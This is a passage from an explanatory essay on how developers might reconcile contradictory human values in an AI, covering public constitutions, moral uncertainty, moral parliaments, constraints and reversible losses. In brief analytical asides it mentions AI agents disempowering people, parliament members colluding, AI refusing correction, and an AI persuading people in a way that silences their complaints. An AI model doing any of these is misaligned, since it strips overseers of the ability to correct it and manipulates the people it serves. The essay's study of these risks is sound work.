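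Merging values that look like duplicates can also lose a distinction, even when every participant agrees. For example, a doctor who keeps quiet about a bad prognosis obeys "do not lie" but breaks "tell people the truth".

The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and tended to describe good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions. It also tended to put contentious topics in a positive light where one might have expected a refusal.

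So a public vote can produce a list of principles that works in practice. The experiment provides little evidence about simplification, because it compared two short lists with different contents. A fairer test would have included a model trained on all the sensible statements, even those that contradict each other.

### Where the criteria disagree

The three criteria often conflict over the same judgement. The table gives a plausible reading of each.

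| Judgement | Suspect origin | The person's own wish | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing newborn babies is wrong | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| A friend's lie is excusable because he is a friend | Drop | Probably drop | Probably drop |
| World A is better than world Z | Drop, according to Huemer | Keep | Keep |
| Huck should help Jim | Keep | Drop | Drop, if his neighbours vote |

Only the friend's lie gets the same result from all three. Developers could require all three to agree before dropping anything. This would keep the last judgement as well as the first, but it would also keep many prejudices that people share and are proud of. It also wouldn't resolve the mere addition paradox, because most people accept all four of its claims and don't want to give any up.

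### Alternatives to dropping a value

An AI could leave some comparisons undecided, as people with incomplete preferences do, rather than resolve every contradiction by choosing a side. Eckersley worked out how much doubt this requires. In the village, if the AI is sure that A+ is better than A and that Z is better than A+, it must also conclude that Z is better than A. It therefore can't leave just one of the three comparisons undecided and must leave at least two.

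Even if the AI uses probabilities instead, every consistent ranking of the worlds violates at least one of claims 1, 2 and 4. The chances of violating each claim therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is a third or more. If a contradiction runs through n comparisons, at least one of the chances is 1/n or more.

That leaves the question of how the AI should act while it is in doubt.

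The AI could score each option under each moral theory, multiply each score by the probability that the theory is right, and add up the results. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to the view that total welfare matters and 90% to the view that average welfare does. Z beats A by 2,000 points on the first view, and A beats Z by 97 on the second. After weighting, Z's advantage is 200 points and A's is about 87, so the AI chooses Z even though it gives a 90% chance to the view on which Z is worse.

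The result depends on treating a point of average welfare as worth the same as a point of total welfare, and nothing in either theory justifies that. If an average point counts ten times as much, A beats Z by 873 to 200, but a version of Z with a million people would score about 300,000. Whatever fixed rate developers choose, Z will score higher than A if its population is large enough.

The AI could avoid such comparisons by following only the theory it finds most credible. But if it gave one theory a 40% chance of being true and two others 30% each, it would ignore those two despite thinking there was a 60% chance that one of them was true. A small change in its confidence could also reverse its decisions.

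In a **moral parliament**, delegates for different moral theories could debate and vote. Suppose the village has three delegates, one each for total welfare, average welfare and excellence. The excellence delegate won't sacrifice the best lives for any number of ordinary ones.

| Delegate | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | Z, A+, A |
| Average welfare | A, Z, A+ |
| Excellence | A+, A, Z |

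The delegates vote two to one for A+ over A, for Z over A+, and for A over Z. Each delegate is consistent, but the majority's preferences form the same cycle as those of a person who holds all four claims. Eckersley points out more generally that the impossibility results also apply to a parliament.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament for a different purpose, to prevent disasters. Its members would be AI systems with different moral outlooks, and it could act only when most or all of them agreed. An argument that misled one member probably wouldn't persuade the rest. As a test, they suggest giving the members made-up evidence against the belief that premature death is bad, then asking them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the parliament required unanimity, a single vote against would block the killing.

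In the village, a parliament that required unanimity would stay with whichever world it started in, because at least one member would oppose any move. This is safe if the starting point is tolerable and waiting does no harm. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach is much less attractive in settings such as motorway driving, where doing nothing can be the most dangerous option. Members might also collude or share the same blind spots, especially if developers made them all from one model.

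**Keeping the value as a limit.** Developers who aren't sure whether a value belongs among the AI's goals could still forbid the AI to act against it. The woman's sympathy for the daughter at the bedside might not give an AI a goal, but it could stop the AI from volunteering a cruel truth to a dying patient. Such limits reduce the danger of omitted attributes, since the AI can't sacrifice what the limits protect.

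But many limits together could leave an AI with few plans. If each of 20 contested values ruled out its own random tenth of the AI's plans, only 12% would be left, and with 50 values only 0.5% would be. Limits can also block things that everyone wants. In an example from Huemer's *Revisionary Intuitionism*, one act takes 1 point from the first person and gives the second person 2, and another act does the reverse. A rule against harming one person to benefit another slightly more may forbid each act, yet doing both leaves each person 1 point better off. Developers could apply the rule to whole packages of acts, but then an AI might find a package that made almost any act permissible.

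Developers could postpone the choice of which values to drop by having the AI act only when one option is clearly better and otherwise ask. Eckersley suggests a similar rule, in which the AI takes the action most likely to be best only if that action leads the runner-up by a set margin. He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain goals would mostly have no reason to disempower people, while those with certain, open-ended goals would almost always try to. He hasn't proved either claim, but if both are true, leaving a contradiction between values in place might be safer than resolving it.

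Postponing a decision harms anyone who needs the answer now. If a hospital can't decide how to ration a drug, patients who die while it deliberates lose as much as if it had decided against them. Supervisors may also answer badly. Eckersley notes that people often miss important principles, and can make a series of choices that each look reasonable but together do harm.

### Who may decide

The more people an AI affects, the more should have a say in its values. Dale and Saad think there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only her. She could reasonably choose to simplify her own values and accept the consequences. But no one person's preferences should govern a system that could shape the future of humanity. For systems in between, such as one that works for a company or a council, they mention combining the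 preferences of those with a stake in what it does.

A vote of this kind never removes the developers' influence, because somebody has to decide who votes, which statements are irrelevant and which express the same idea. The voters in Collective Constitutional AI were all American, although people in many other countries would use a model like the one these voters helped to shape.

Any method that looks for agreement is most likely to cut the values of small groups. A religious community of one person in 500 would have about two members in a sample of 1,000, too few for any program to identify as a separate opinion group. Their distinctive values would look like scattered disagreement within a larger group. People who write little, or who write in languages with few speakers, are at a similar disadvantage when developers rely on what a language model has learnt from text.

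Some of those affected can't take part. Children and animals have no vote, and the 990 extra villagers don't exist in world A, so no survey there could include them.

It seems right to exclude some values. Dale and Saad point out that humanity includes sadists, and few people would want an AI to give weight to their pleasure in cruelty. But a filter for outliers would exclude sadists' values only because they are rare, and it would also have excluded those of the first opponents of slavery. Developers should therefore justify each exclusion by what is wrong with the value itself, and let the people who hold it reply. A religious community might well be able to defend its values, but a sadist would have no good answer to the objection that his pleasure requires a victim.

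### Losses that can be undone

Even a fair procedure will sometimes drop the wrong thing, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can put it back. Suppose developers are 95% sure that a value is just a bias. If they are right, dropping it makes people better off by 1 point a year for a century. If they are wrong, it costs 30 points a year. When nobody can reverse the decision, the expected result is

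0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −55

If people would notice a mistake and correct it after five years, the expected result is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 150 = 87.5

The evidence against the value is the same in both cases, but dropping it is reasonable only in the second. Dale and Saad compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who will make many mistakes and most needs to avoid those that would destroy her future. Developers therefore need much stronger evidence to drop a value whose loss could lead to deaths, extinctions or an AI that refuses correction than to drop one that affects the tone of the AI's answers.

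Developers can restore a dropped value if they have kept the raw judgements on file, but somebody has to want it back. If the AI tells every dying patient the blunt truth, patients and their families will complain, and developers can look up the woman's verdict on the daughter and reinstate it. If the AI also persuades people that comforting lies are contemptible, the complaints will stop and nobody will have a reason to look for the verdict, even though it is still on file.
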